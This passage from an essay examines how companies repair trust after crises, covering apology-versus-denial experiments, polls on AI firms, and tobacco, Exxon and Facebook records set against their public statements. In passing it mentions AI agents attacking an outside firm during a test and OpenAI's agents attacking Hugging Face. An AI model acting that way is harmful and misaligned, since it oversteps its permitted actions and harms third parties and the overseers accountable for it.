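In a second experiment, another 444 students saw the same interviews and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. A separate pilot group of 71 students rated her immediately before and after the accusation, which gives a rough idea of how much damage her reply had to repair. The table shows how the students rated her integrity on a scale from 1 to 7.

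| Accusation | Before the accusation | After it, before any reply | After an apology | After a denial | Apology, then proof of guilt | Denial, then proof of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the tax code | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Deliberate dishonesty | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 | 2.63 | 2.72 |

When the charge was ignorance, an apology raised trust in her to the pilot group's starting level, about 0.9 standard deviations higher than a denial did. When the charge was dishonesty, a denial did better by about 1.3 standard deviations. Kim and colleagues attribute these large effects to how people judge character. One success convinces us that someone is skilled, and we forgive a failure because skilled people have bad days. But we think only a dishonest person would cheat, so a single admission convinces us that someone is dishonest, and a promise to reform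 does little to change that.

The last two figures in the bottom row are troubling because an applicant who cheated, lied about it and was found out ended with the same reputation for integrity as one who had confessed at the start. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and warn that the penalty may be too small to discourage lying. They may understate the penalty, since the students were much less willing to hire the exposed liar (2.82 out of 7) than the applicant who had confessed (4.07). Even after the board had cleared an innocent applicant, students rated her integrity at 3.39 if she had falsely confessed to dishonesty, compared with 5.30 if she had truthfully denied it.

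The tax return was the same in every version, and only the description of the motive changed. A company can often influence that description. Suppose an AI developer releases a model without a safety test that it had promised to run. These results suggest that the public would largely forgive incompetence, such as underestimating how long the test would take, but would be less forgiving of bad faith, such as skipping the test to beat a competitor. A developer that skipped the test to beat a competitor would therefore gain by saying it had underestimated the time, so a reader should check whether the company is apologising for what it did.

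Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, ran a similar experiment about a company. They gave 282 students at Lund University in Sweden newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented Swedish energy firm whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials on company instructions. In the weak-evidence version, investigators had proved nothing and the officials denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, the article showed a still from hidden-camera footage of an Indian official accepting a bribe. Two days later in the story, Renergi either admitted the bribery and apologised, or flatly denied it.

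The researchers expected denial to work better than apology when the evidence was weak, and apology to work better when it was strong. With weak evidence, denial did earn a higher integrity rating than apology, 3.59 to 2.44. But denial also rated higher on integrity when the evidence was strong, 3.16 to 2.43, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. In that case, the two replies did equally well on perceived ability and on willingness to rely on the company.

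Fuoli and colleagues offer several explanations for the denial's advantage and admit that they thought of them afterwards. The students rated the "strong" evidence at 4.84 out of 7, so many still had doubts. The denial gave no argument that anyone could rebut. Swedes also have unusually high trust in their courts and may have assumed that a guilty firm would not dare to lie. I would give the first explanation more weight, because denial lost its advantage in the accountant experiment, where the proof was conclusive. Every integrity rating was below the midpoint of the scale, so people who read the denial still distrusted the company, but less. Nobody rated Renergi before it replied, so the experiment cannot show how much trust either reply restored.

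Other experimenters have found that apology protects a company better than denial. Fuoli and colleagues point out that those studies mostly describe accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, in which the company plainly had some part. The apologies also tended to come with other offers, such as a drug company's offer in one experiment to pay the patients' medical bills. The advice to apologise has its best support where the harm is undeniable and looks unintended, as when a user publishes a chatbot's dangerous answer. It has much less support as a way of winning trust where critics accuse a company of hiding a danger it knew about, which is the kind of accusation on which the public most needs the truth.

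### How much the reply matters

Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, combined 35 investigations from 24 studies, published between 1990 and early 2015, of Coombs's situational crisis communication theory. On average, the more people blamed an organisation, the worse they thought of its reputation, with a correlation of -0.54 on a scale from -1 to 1. Using the response that the theory recommends was associated with a better reputation, with an average correlation of 0.23.

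Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so blame accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation and a well-matched response for about 5%. On this evidence, a company's reputation after a crisis depends far more on whether people think it was at fault than on whether it follows Coombs's advice about what to say. The smaller effect is still useful to a company. If half of the participants saw a matched response and half did not, a correlation of 0.23 would mean a gap in reputation of nearly half a standard deviation.

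The comparison also overstates the importance of blame a little. When the same person rates both the company's responsibility and its reputation, a general dislike of the company can affect both ratings. A company's reply can also change how much people blame it, for example by presenting a foreseeable failure as a surprise, so the larger correlation for blame may include some of the effect of communication.

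Ma and Zhan found that the benefit of matching varied with the type of crisis, the choice of participants, the fictional scenario and how researchers measured reputation. In his reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepted that the theory has limits and that other approaches sometimes work better. AI companies face crises that the original experimenters did not have in mind, such as an agent attacking an outside firm during a test, so the theory's average success is weak evidence that it will work in those crises.

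### Disclosing first

Researchers first tested "stealing thunder", or disclosing one's own bad news before someone else does, in mock trials. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle, 1993) found that damaging evidence hurt a party less when its own lawyer mentioned it first. *Stealing thunder* (Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found a similar effect for companies. People who learned of a crisis from the company itself rated the company as more credible, and the crisis as less severe, than people who learned of it from someone else.

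An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe (2012) found in *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* that a company that had disclosed its own crisis could simply give the facts. Adding an apology or similar reply brought no further benefit unless the company had let others break the news. When Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper tested journalists and journalism students in 2003, the participants trusted a spokesperson more for disclosing first but were also more interested in the story, so a company can't count on early disclosure to keep a problem out of the news.

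Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) came closest to explaining why disclosing damaging information first works, in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*. They concluded that mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging because the client's side had volunteered it. The benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the tactic had been used on them. If the same is true outside court, a journalist can undo much of the effect by reporting that a company published its account only after learning that a story was coming.

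### Experiments about AI

In *AI-washing* (2025), Greg Nyilasy and Harsha Gangadharbatla studied companies that lie about whether they use AI. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from an invented firm, PWXL, which claimed either that it used AI or that it did not. In the scenario, the customer fell ill months later, received less cover than expected, and learned whether the firm had used AI to calculate the amount. The table shows participants' average attitude to the company, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

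| What PWXL did | PWXL had said it used AI | PWXL had said it did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 2.49 (true) | 2.12 (false) |
| Did not use AI | 2.44 (false) | 3.39 (true) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare the lie with the truth within each column. By this measure, falsely claiming to use AI did no harm, while falsely denying it lowered attitudes by 0.97 standard deviations and willingness to renew the policy by 0.78. They infer that customers expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI but feel betrayed when companies conceal it.

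Within each column, however, the honest firm and the lying firm also differ in whether AI decided the customer's payment. Comparing along the rows keeps the firm's conduct fixed and changes only its claim. A firm that used AI lost 0.37 points by denying it, while a firm that did not use AI lost 0.95 points by claiming that it did. On willingness to renew, the losses were 0.09 and 0.84. Of the four groups, the three that gave low ratings were those in which the firm used AI or claimed to. Even the honest firm that used AI left people feeling betrayed (5.06 out of 7, against 5.51 for the firm that hid it). Many participants probably just disliked the idea of AI in health insurance. The experiment is good evidence that concealment looks bad once exposed, but rather weak evidence that the public forgives exaggeration.

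Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, studied chatbots' apologies for their own mistakes. They showed 162 people three conversations with a chatbot. In one it steered a woman towards nursing or teaching, in another it cited a research paper that did not exist, and in the third it gave a confusing reservation time. Participants compared apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair. Every apology was followed by the same correction. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on the harm to the user, and an explanatory one gave the cause of the error.

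People preferred explanatory apologies overall and liked the rote apology least. After the sexist career advice, they preferred the empathetic apology, partly because the explanatory one blamed stereotypes in the training data, which some participants took as an excuse. They had no clear preference after the invented citation. About 12% of the reasons people gave for rejecting an explanatory apology were that it made excuses or shifted blame.

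The apology in this experiment comes from the chatbot, so it is poor evidence about the company. A chatbot can apologize fluently without anyone at the developer regretting the error or even knowing about it. Some participants seemed aware of this difference, since about 31% of those who explained their views on chatbots' responsibility said that control lay with the humans who make or use them. The researchers also measured which text people preferred, so the results don't show whether any apology restored trust. The objection to blaming the training data probably does apply to companies, though, because the developer chose that data.

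### What the polls say

In polls, the result depends a good deal on whether the question is about the technology or about the people in charge of it.

| Pollster and date of interviews | What people answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew, August 2024 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
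| Gallup and Bentley University, May 2025 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% trusted them "some" or "a lot", up from 21% in 2023 |
| Pew, June 2025 | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |

Pew's 59% figure, published in April 2025, is now more than two years old. In April 2026, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* still reported that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. It also cited a Gallup finding that only 22% of Generation Z, the youngest adults and teenagers, feel excited about AI. Gallup's figure a year earlier was 36%.

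Gallup's 31% and Pew's 59% measure different things. Gallup asked about businesses in general, including, for example, a bank that uses AI to sort its post, and offered "some" as an answer. Someone with "some" trust in ordinary businesses may have little confidence in the few companies that build the most powerful models. None of the questions in the table mentions OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or is about whether a company's statements about risk are true. That is a separate question from general trust, since a person might distrust Anthropic's motives and still believe its test results.

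Using AI is not a sign of trust. Axios quotes a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who feels she has to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if that conflicts with her ethics.

### Do warnings lower trust?

Executives disagree about why the public dislikes AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing," also said that doomerism had not helped, according to Axios. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who is often accused of frightening the public, agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" whose causes go back decades, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted in August. He thought ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them. He also thought that cheerful advertising would not help, that AI companies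 had yet to deliver on their promises, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

Both men have an interest in the answer, since Altman's explanation blames a competitor and Amodei's clears himself. The choice between the two explanations has to rest on the data as far as possible.

If warnings were the main cause, public concern should have grown as the warnings accumulated. Pew's polls partly support this. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed their statement about extinction in May 2023. But ChatGPT had appeared only in November 2022, and in those months people were also reading about cheating students, invented facts and threatened jobs. Since then the figure has stayed at about half while executives have continued to issue warnings,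 and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose by 10 points in Gallup's polls over two of those years. Either the early warnings had already had their effect or something else caused most of the increase in concern.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against the suspicion that talk of extinction distracts the public from what AI is already doing. The experiments tested only the public's concern, so legislators with limited time might still be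 distracted.

Altman's argument also assumes that fear of AI leads to distrust of the companies, but Hoes and Gilardi measured worry about the technology. Someone frightened by an executive's warning about AI has believed the executive. Warnings could therefore make AI less popular while making the people who issue them more credible. Testing this would require comparing trust in a company after its chief executive has warned of a danger with trust after the same person has played it down.

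Amodei is right that the distrust is older than the warnings. The share of Americans who told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business fell from 34% in 1975 to about 15% in recent years. The share for large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In Pew's long-running series, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from about three quarters in 1964 to less than a quarter now.

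In two of the experiments, general distrust explained little of how people judged a particular company. Fuoli and colleagues found that students' distrust of corporations in general had almost no correlation with how they rated Renergi's integrity (-0.02) and only a weak one with their willingness to rely on the firm (-0.15). In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's insurance experiment, people's view of PWXL had a correlation of 0.31 with their existing view of the insurance industry and 0.21 with their view of AI. General attitudes therefore do carry over to individual firms, but they account for a tenth or less of the differences in how people saw them, and what the firm said and did still mattered after the researchers controlled for those attitudes. The carry-over is probably stronger for real firms, because participants had no history with the invented ones. Even so, an AI company that blames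 its reputation on decades of distrust is ignoring the effect of its own conduct.

Amodei's remedy, delivering benefits such as a cure for cancer, is the weakest part of his account. Curing cancer would be excellent evidence of ability, but by his own description the public complains that companies are trying to cheat it, which is a complaint about integrity and goodwill. Kim and colleagues describe how people discount good deeds when they judge integrity, because dishonest people also behave well when it benefits them. The drug industry has delivered cures, yet in August 2023, less than three years after the first Covid-19 vaccines, only 18% of Americans rated it positively in Gallup's poll of business sectors, one of the lowest scores of any industry. Patients who benefit can still object to the price or to what the company concealed about side effects. Benefits might well make people like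 AI more, as Amodei hopes, but I see little reason to expect them to make people believe what AI companies say about risk.

Some of the opposition has more local causes. Axios, citing CNBC, reports that opponents blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, and that voters in one Missouri town removed half of the city council over another project. Residents can object to the noise or the electricity bills regardless of whether they think the owner is honest or have heard warnings about extinction.

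Ma and Zhan's results suggest that after a crisis, people's view of who was to blame matters more than the company's messages. They also suggest that Paul Argenti, a specialist in corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, was too optimistic, at least about crises, when he told Axios that the first company to understand communication "is going to win".

### From the questionnaire to a real crisis

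Participants in these experiments read or watched one accusation and one reply, then answered questions within minutes. In a real crisis the company speaks many times, journalists and rivals contradict it, and new documents come out for months. Fuoli and colleagues stress that they measured only the immediate reaction and that a denial may do more damage than an apology in the long run, as Gillespie and Dietz argue. Denial may therefore do so well because the experiments are so short. Real crises also rarely have an accountancy board or similar body to settle the facts right after the company replies. If an AI company denies having ignored its testers' warnings, the evidence may take years to come out in a lawsuit, or never come out, and until it does the company keeps whatever trust its denial won.

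The participants, often students with nothing at stake, also said what they would do but did not have to do it. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot will not respond to an apology the way a student responds to a paragraph about Renergi. People also follow real crises less closely than participants follow an experiment. Even in the short accountant experiment, about a quarter of the students in the second study got at least one fact wrong about the accusation, the reply or the ruling.

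Polls can't easily separate the effect of an incident from the effect of the company's response. Suppose a pollster had asked Americans whether they trusted OpenAI in June 2026, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September, after it had published its report. A fall in trust would combine the effects of the attack and the report. The pollster couldn't separate them, because no group of Americans heard about the attack but got a different response from OpenAI.

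## Tobacco, oil and social media: internal documents compared with public statements

Researchers compare a company's public statements with its internal documents from the same years to find out whether the company believed what it said. Companies seldom volunteer these documents. Courts forced the tobacco industry to hand over most of its papers, journalists obtained many of Exxon's, and a Facebook employee copied thousands of pages before she resigned.

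A mismatch between a company's internal documents and its public statements is not always a lie. To show that the company lied, the internal document should record what people there had concluded rather than a worry someone had raised, since somebody in any large firm will have raised almost every possible worry. The public statement has to come after the discovery and concern the same danger, and the people who approved it should have known what the company's scientists knew, or have chosen not to ask. A company may also reasonably call a danger unproven while independent scientists are still arguing about it, so the researcher needs a way to decide when the argument ended.

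### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Researchers had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers, and had recently produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John Hill, the firm's head, persuaded the executives that paying for research would serve them better than ignoring it, because it would help them create doubt. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

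On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that appeared in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text. The companies wrote that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board with no interest in the cigarette industry.

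In Benoit's terms, the advertisement combines denial with corrective action. Much of it was defensible in 1954, when some eminent scientists still questioned the link. But the companies also wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and a claim about belief can be checked only against internal documents. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, one of the companies behind the advertisement, had surveyed the research for the company and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His survey is only modest evidence that the executives were lying eleven months later, because one chemist's reading of the literature is not a company's settled view.

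In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, which he called an addictive drug. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The best-known document is a Brown & Williamson memo of 1969, whose author wrote "Doubt is our product" because he saw doubt as the best way to compete with what the public already took to be fact. In the same passage, he wrote that people within the business regarded the effects of smoking on health as controversial, and that he hoped to put across what he considered the real facts. Critics often quote the line as a confession that the industry knew the truth, but the memo is better evidence of a strategy of spreading doubt. A company with such a strategy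 has no reason to stop when the science is settled.

The research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, funded genuine scientists, but much of their work had little to do with whether smoking caused disease. Researchers who later compared the companies' 1954 promises with their internal documents concluded that the companies had broken those promises. They found that industry officials doubted the programme's scientific value and that the industry often kept findings against smoking to itself.

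The United States government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. In August 2006, after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in *United States v. Philip Morris*. In passages collected by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, she found that the companies had known many of the facts about disease and addiction for at least 50 years and had "consistently, repeatedly and with enormous skill and sophistication" denied them. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she singled out the industry's lawyers, who she said played an "absolutely central role" in the fraud. The companies pointed to their agreements with state attorneys general and to voluntary changes that they called irrevocable. Her findings deserve more weight than a selection of quotations, because both sides called witnesses and disputed each other's reading of the documents, and the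 appeals court upheld most of her judgment.

Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. After the companies had contested the order for years, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tobacco Companies to Begin Issuing Court-Ordered Statements in Tobacco Racketeering Suit* (2017) announced that the first statement would appear on 24 November 2017, in more than 50 newspapers and on television. By then the appeals court had removed a sentence telling readers that a court had found the companies deliberately deceived the public, so the statements corrected the facts about smoking without mentioning the deception. Kessler's order also covered signs in shops, which the companies fought in court for 16 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc. et al*.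 The two sides then reached an agreement, and the signs went up in nearly 200,000 stores from October 2023.

The corrections had a limited effect. The American Cancer Society's *Advances in Tobacco Control* reports that national exposure to the newspaper and television statements was 40.6%, and lower among the groups most at risk of using tobacco. In a follow-up study, smokers who had seen more of the messages were more likely to intend to quit, but no more likely to have tried to quit. The corrections also came after half a century of reassurance had influenced several generations of smokers, including many who had died.

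### Oil

In 2015 journalists at InsideClimate News, the *Los Angeles Times* and Columbia University published internal papers in which Exxon's scientists had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil (2015) answered that its scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on climate and helped write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the science. It acknowledged that critics would fault its past membership of coalitions that opposed climate policies it described as ineffective. The company posted some of the internal papers itself and challenged the public to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind".

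Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, classified 187 documents by whether they accepted that global warming was real and human-caused, cast doubt on it, did both, or took no position. The documents were internal papers, peer-reviewed work, other publications such as speeches and reports, and *New York Times* "advertorials", which are paid advertisements that look like opinion articles. To allow for honest uncertainty, the study did not count doubts that warming was real against the company up to 1990, or doubts that humans were causing it up to 1995, the years in which the IPCC reached those conclusions.

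| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Position of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | Mostly doubts that were reasonable at the time |
| Peer-reviewed work | 72 | 47 | 83% | 11% mixed, 4% reasonable doubt, 2% doubt |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% mixed, 17% doubt |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% doubt, 8% mixed |

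Allowing for reasonable doubt greatly changes the results for the internal papers, nearly all of which date from before 1990. Without that allowance, 61% both accepted and doubted human-caused warming, 22% only doubted it and 17% only accepted it. Exxon's staff wrote in a 1982 briefing that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but their best estimate in the same briefing was that doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Exxon's scientists thought warming was likely and said how unsure they were, as good scientists would have done in 1982, so the popular summary that Exxon privately knew what it publicly denied is too simple.

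The advertorials described the uncertainty in climate science but left out that most researchers, including the company's own, expected substantial warming. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto treaty on emissions, Mobil told readers that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil". Nine of the 21 advertorials that expressed doubt appeared that year, two years after the IPCC had reported a discernible human influence on the climate. Many of their sentences were literally true but misled by omission. Scientists could not "predict with certainty" how much temperatures would rise, for example, and still cannot. An advertorial in 2000 went further by using a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to emphasise natural variation. Lloyd Keigwin, who had produced the data, called this use of them "very misleading".

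ExxonMobil published its climate research in journals, so the company is right that it did not hide the research. But Supran and Oreskes accuse it of telling scientists one thing and newspaper readers another. Few newspaper readers would have seen the journal articles, so a company can publish its research and still mislead the public.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts with the temperatures that followed. It covered 16 projections from seven internal memos and five journal papers dated 1977 to 2003. Exxon's own scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, meaning they differed from observed warming by no more than the margin of statistical error. The percentage depended on whether the comparison used warming over time or warming per unit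 of heat-trapping effect. The average forecast was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as forecasts by university and government scientists.

A projection with wide error bars passes this test more easily, so the study also gave each model a skill score, which measures how much closer it came to the observed temperatures than a forecast of no warming. The company's models averaged 67 to 75%, similar to the independent ones, so its information was as good as anyone's. But nobody could tell in 1982 which forecasts would turn out right, so accuracy measured in 2019 doesn't show how confident the company was then. The best evidence against the company is still what it said after 1995.

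### The company's objections

ExxonMobil called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous" and the work of activists campaigning against the company. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) gives a long chronology of contacts between campaigners, plaintiffs' lawyers, state officials and Rockefeller charities, which had paid for some of the original journalism. It also quotes a post from 2015, two years before Oreskes published the study, in which she said that of course Exxon had misled the public. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped to pay for the study. Supran and colleagues disclose that Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell the companies' shares. These are good reasons to check the work closely, but they do not show that it is wrong.

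Kimberly Neuendorf, a communication professor at Cleveland State University, made a more technical criticism. The Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* quotes her view that the people who classify documents should not know what the researchers hope to find, whereas here the researchers classified the documents themselves. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports that ExxonMobil filed her critique in a Texas court. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that ExxonMobil had hired her to defend it against lawsuits and that no peer-reviewed journal had published her report.

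That reply is about her motives, and her point about method stands. Supran and Oreskes each classified a random sample separately and agreed on the overall position of 89% of it, but two people with the same expectations can make the same mistakes. In their 2020 follow-up, research assistants weeded out irrelevant advertisements, but the two historians still did the final classification. But the gap between 83% and 12% is too wide for moderate bias to explain, and they published quotations from every document so that others could check.

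ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup made the company's best objection, that the study treated two firms as one. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999. Most of the internal papers were Exxon's, while the advertorials before the merger were Mobil's, so the study partly compared what one company knew with what another said. Supran and Oreskes replied that the merged company inherited responsibility for both, which is a good answer about blame but does not show what Mobil knew. They also pointed to a 1983 Mobil status report, which noted the scientific uncertainty but warned that doubling carbon dioxide might raise average temperatures by 1.7 to 3.3°C and flood coastal cities. The report added that public alarm might lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel". After the merger, ExxonMobil continued to cast doubt on climate change in its own name.

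Swarup also complained that the study had covered less than 3% of the companies' advertorials. Supran and Oreskes searched further in 2020 and examined 1,448 advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with climate. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the first sample. Over the whole period from 1972 to 2009, the figure was 51%. The additional advertisements weaken the result somewhat but leave a large gap between the internal documents and the public statements.

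The study and the documents have not settled the legal question. In 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that ExxonMobil had defrauded investors over how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The case concerned the company's financial statements, not its advertorials, and the judge said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change.

### Social media

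Facebook's first major crisis of trust arose because it did not disclose what it already knew. A researcher's personality quiz had collected data from about 270,000 people who installed it and from their friends, up to 87 million users in all. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the users.

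On the evening of 16 March 2018, hours before two newspapers published the story, Facebook announced that it had suspended Cambridge Analytica. Disclosing bad news before others do is known as "stealing thunder", but here it was almost no evidence of honesty, because the news was about to come out anyway. One of the company's lawyers denied that there had been a data breach, arguing that people had "knowingly provided their information". Millions of them had not; their data was collected because their friends had taken a quiz. Within days Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called the affair a breach of trust and apologised in newspaper advertisements.

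In 2019, Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission and $100 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission case that bears more directly on statements about risk. The SEC alleged that for more than two years Facebook had warned investors that its users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. Such a warning can mislead even if it is literally true. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charge.

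In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave internal company research to the *Wall Street Journal* and to the authorities, and then testified to the Senate. According to one slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. In March that year, Zuckerberg had told Congress that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. The disclosures also described a programme that exempted prominent users from some of the ordinary rules. Facebook had told its Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its decisions, that the programme affected a small number of decisions, but it covered 5.8 million users in 2020.

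The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, replied that journalists had mischaracterised its research. It said that some of the studies used as few as 40 teenagers, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Body image was the exception. Some of these corrections are fair. The headline on one slide was that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls, but the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. The girls were also judging for themselves what had caused their feelings, which people do badly. Leaked slides therefore need as much scrutiny as press releases. Meta's defence is weaker on candour, because it published the favourable and unfavourable findings together only after the leak.

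In a court filing unsealed in November 2025, lawyers for American school districts and other plaintiffs alleged that Meta had worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study people who stopped using Facebook for a week. The plaintiffs said these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project, code-named Mercury. According to the filing, one employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman said the company had stopped because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were quoting selectively.

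Meta's objection to the method is plausible, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But outside economists paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in a larger experiment, published in 2020, and found a small improvement in wellbeing. Meta could have repeated its study with a better design, or published it with a warning about its weaknesses. If the filing is accurate, the company did neither and later told Congress that it could not quantify harm to teenage girls.

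Juries reached the first verdicts over social media's harm to minors in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70%. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. Meta and Google said they would appeal, and thousands of similar claims were pending. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one plaintiff, so it does not settle how much social media harms teenagers in general. The New Mexico verdict bears more directly on trust, because it concerned what Meta had told the public.

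### What the industries had in common

Some of the resemblance between industries comes from direct contact. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the American sugar industry created a foundation in 1943 to pay for research that supported its position. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. In other cases, companies probably responded similarly because they had similar problems.

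| Technique | Tobacco | Oil | Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research | Financed a committee that a public relations firm ran | Cited its own scientists' papers in its defence | Worked with academics while controlling what data they saw |
| Stressing uncertainty | "No proof" that smoking caused cancer | Science "too uncertain" for a treaty | Studies too small or flawed to show harm |
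| Shifting responsibility to users | Argued in court that smokers had made their own choice | Attributed emissions to consumers' demand for energy | Told users that they had knowingly shared their data |
| Promising self-regulation | Voluntary codes on marketing | Industry guidelines for cutting emissions | A company-funded board to review its decisions |

Honest companies also use all of these techniques. A firm that finds a possible danger ought to pay for research into it, and to say so if the results are uncertain. In the worst cases, the techniques were dishonest because of their purpose, which internal papers revealed. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, prepared for a large British tobacco company, which showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements did not work. The industry promoted them to head off binding rules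 and gain credibility with governments.

In a milder example, the oil industry explained in the 2008 edition of its guidelines how to reduce greenhouse gases, and added that it did not mean to imply a direct connection between its emissions and "the phenomenon commonly referred to as climate change".

A company can also shift responsibility through its choice of words. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, used software to compare the words in 180 of the company's documents and found that it had publicly favoured the terms climate "risk" and consumer "demand". Of the advertorials from 2005 onwards that at least implicitly accepted human-caused warming, 87% used the word "risk", and none said outright that humans were causing the warming. A company spokesman, quoted in Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil's Messaging Shifted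 Blame for Warming to Consumers*, responded that ExxonMobil supports the Paris climate agreement and is helping its customers reduce their emissions. The emphasis on demand isn't false, since consumers do burn the fuel, but it leaves out the company's efforts to influence what consumers and governments decided.

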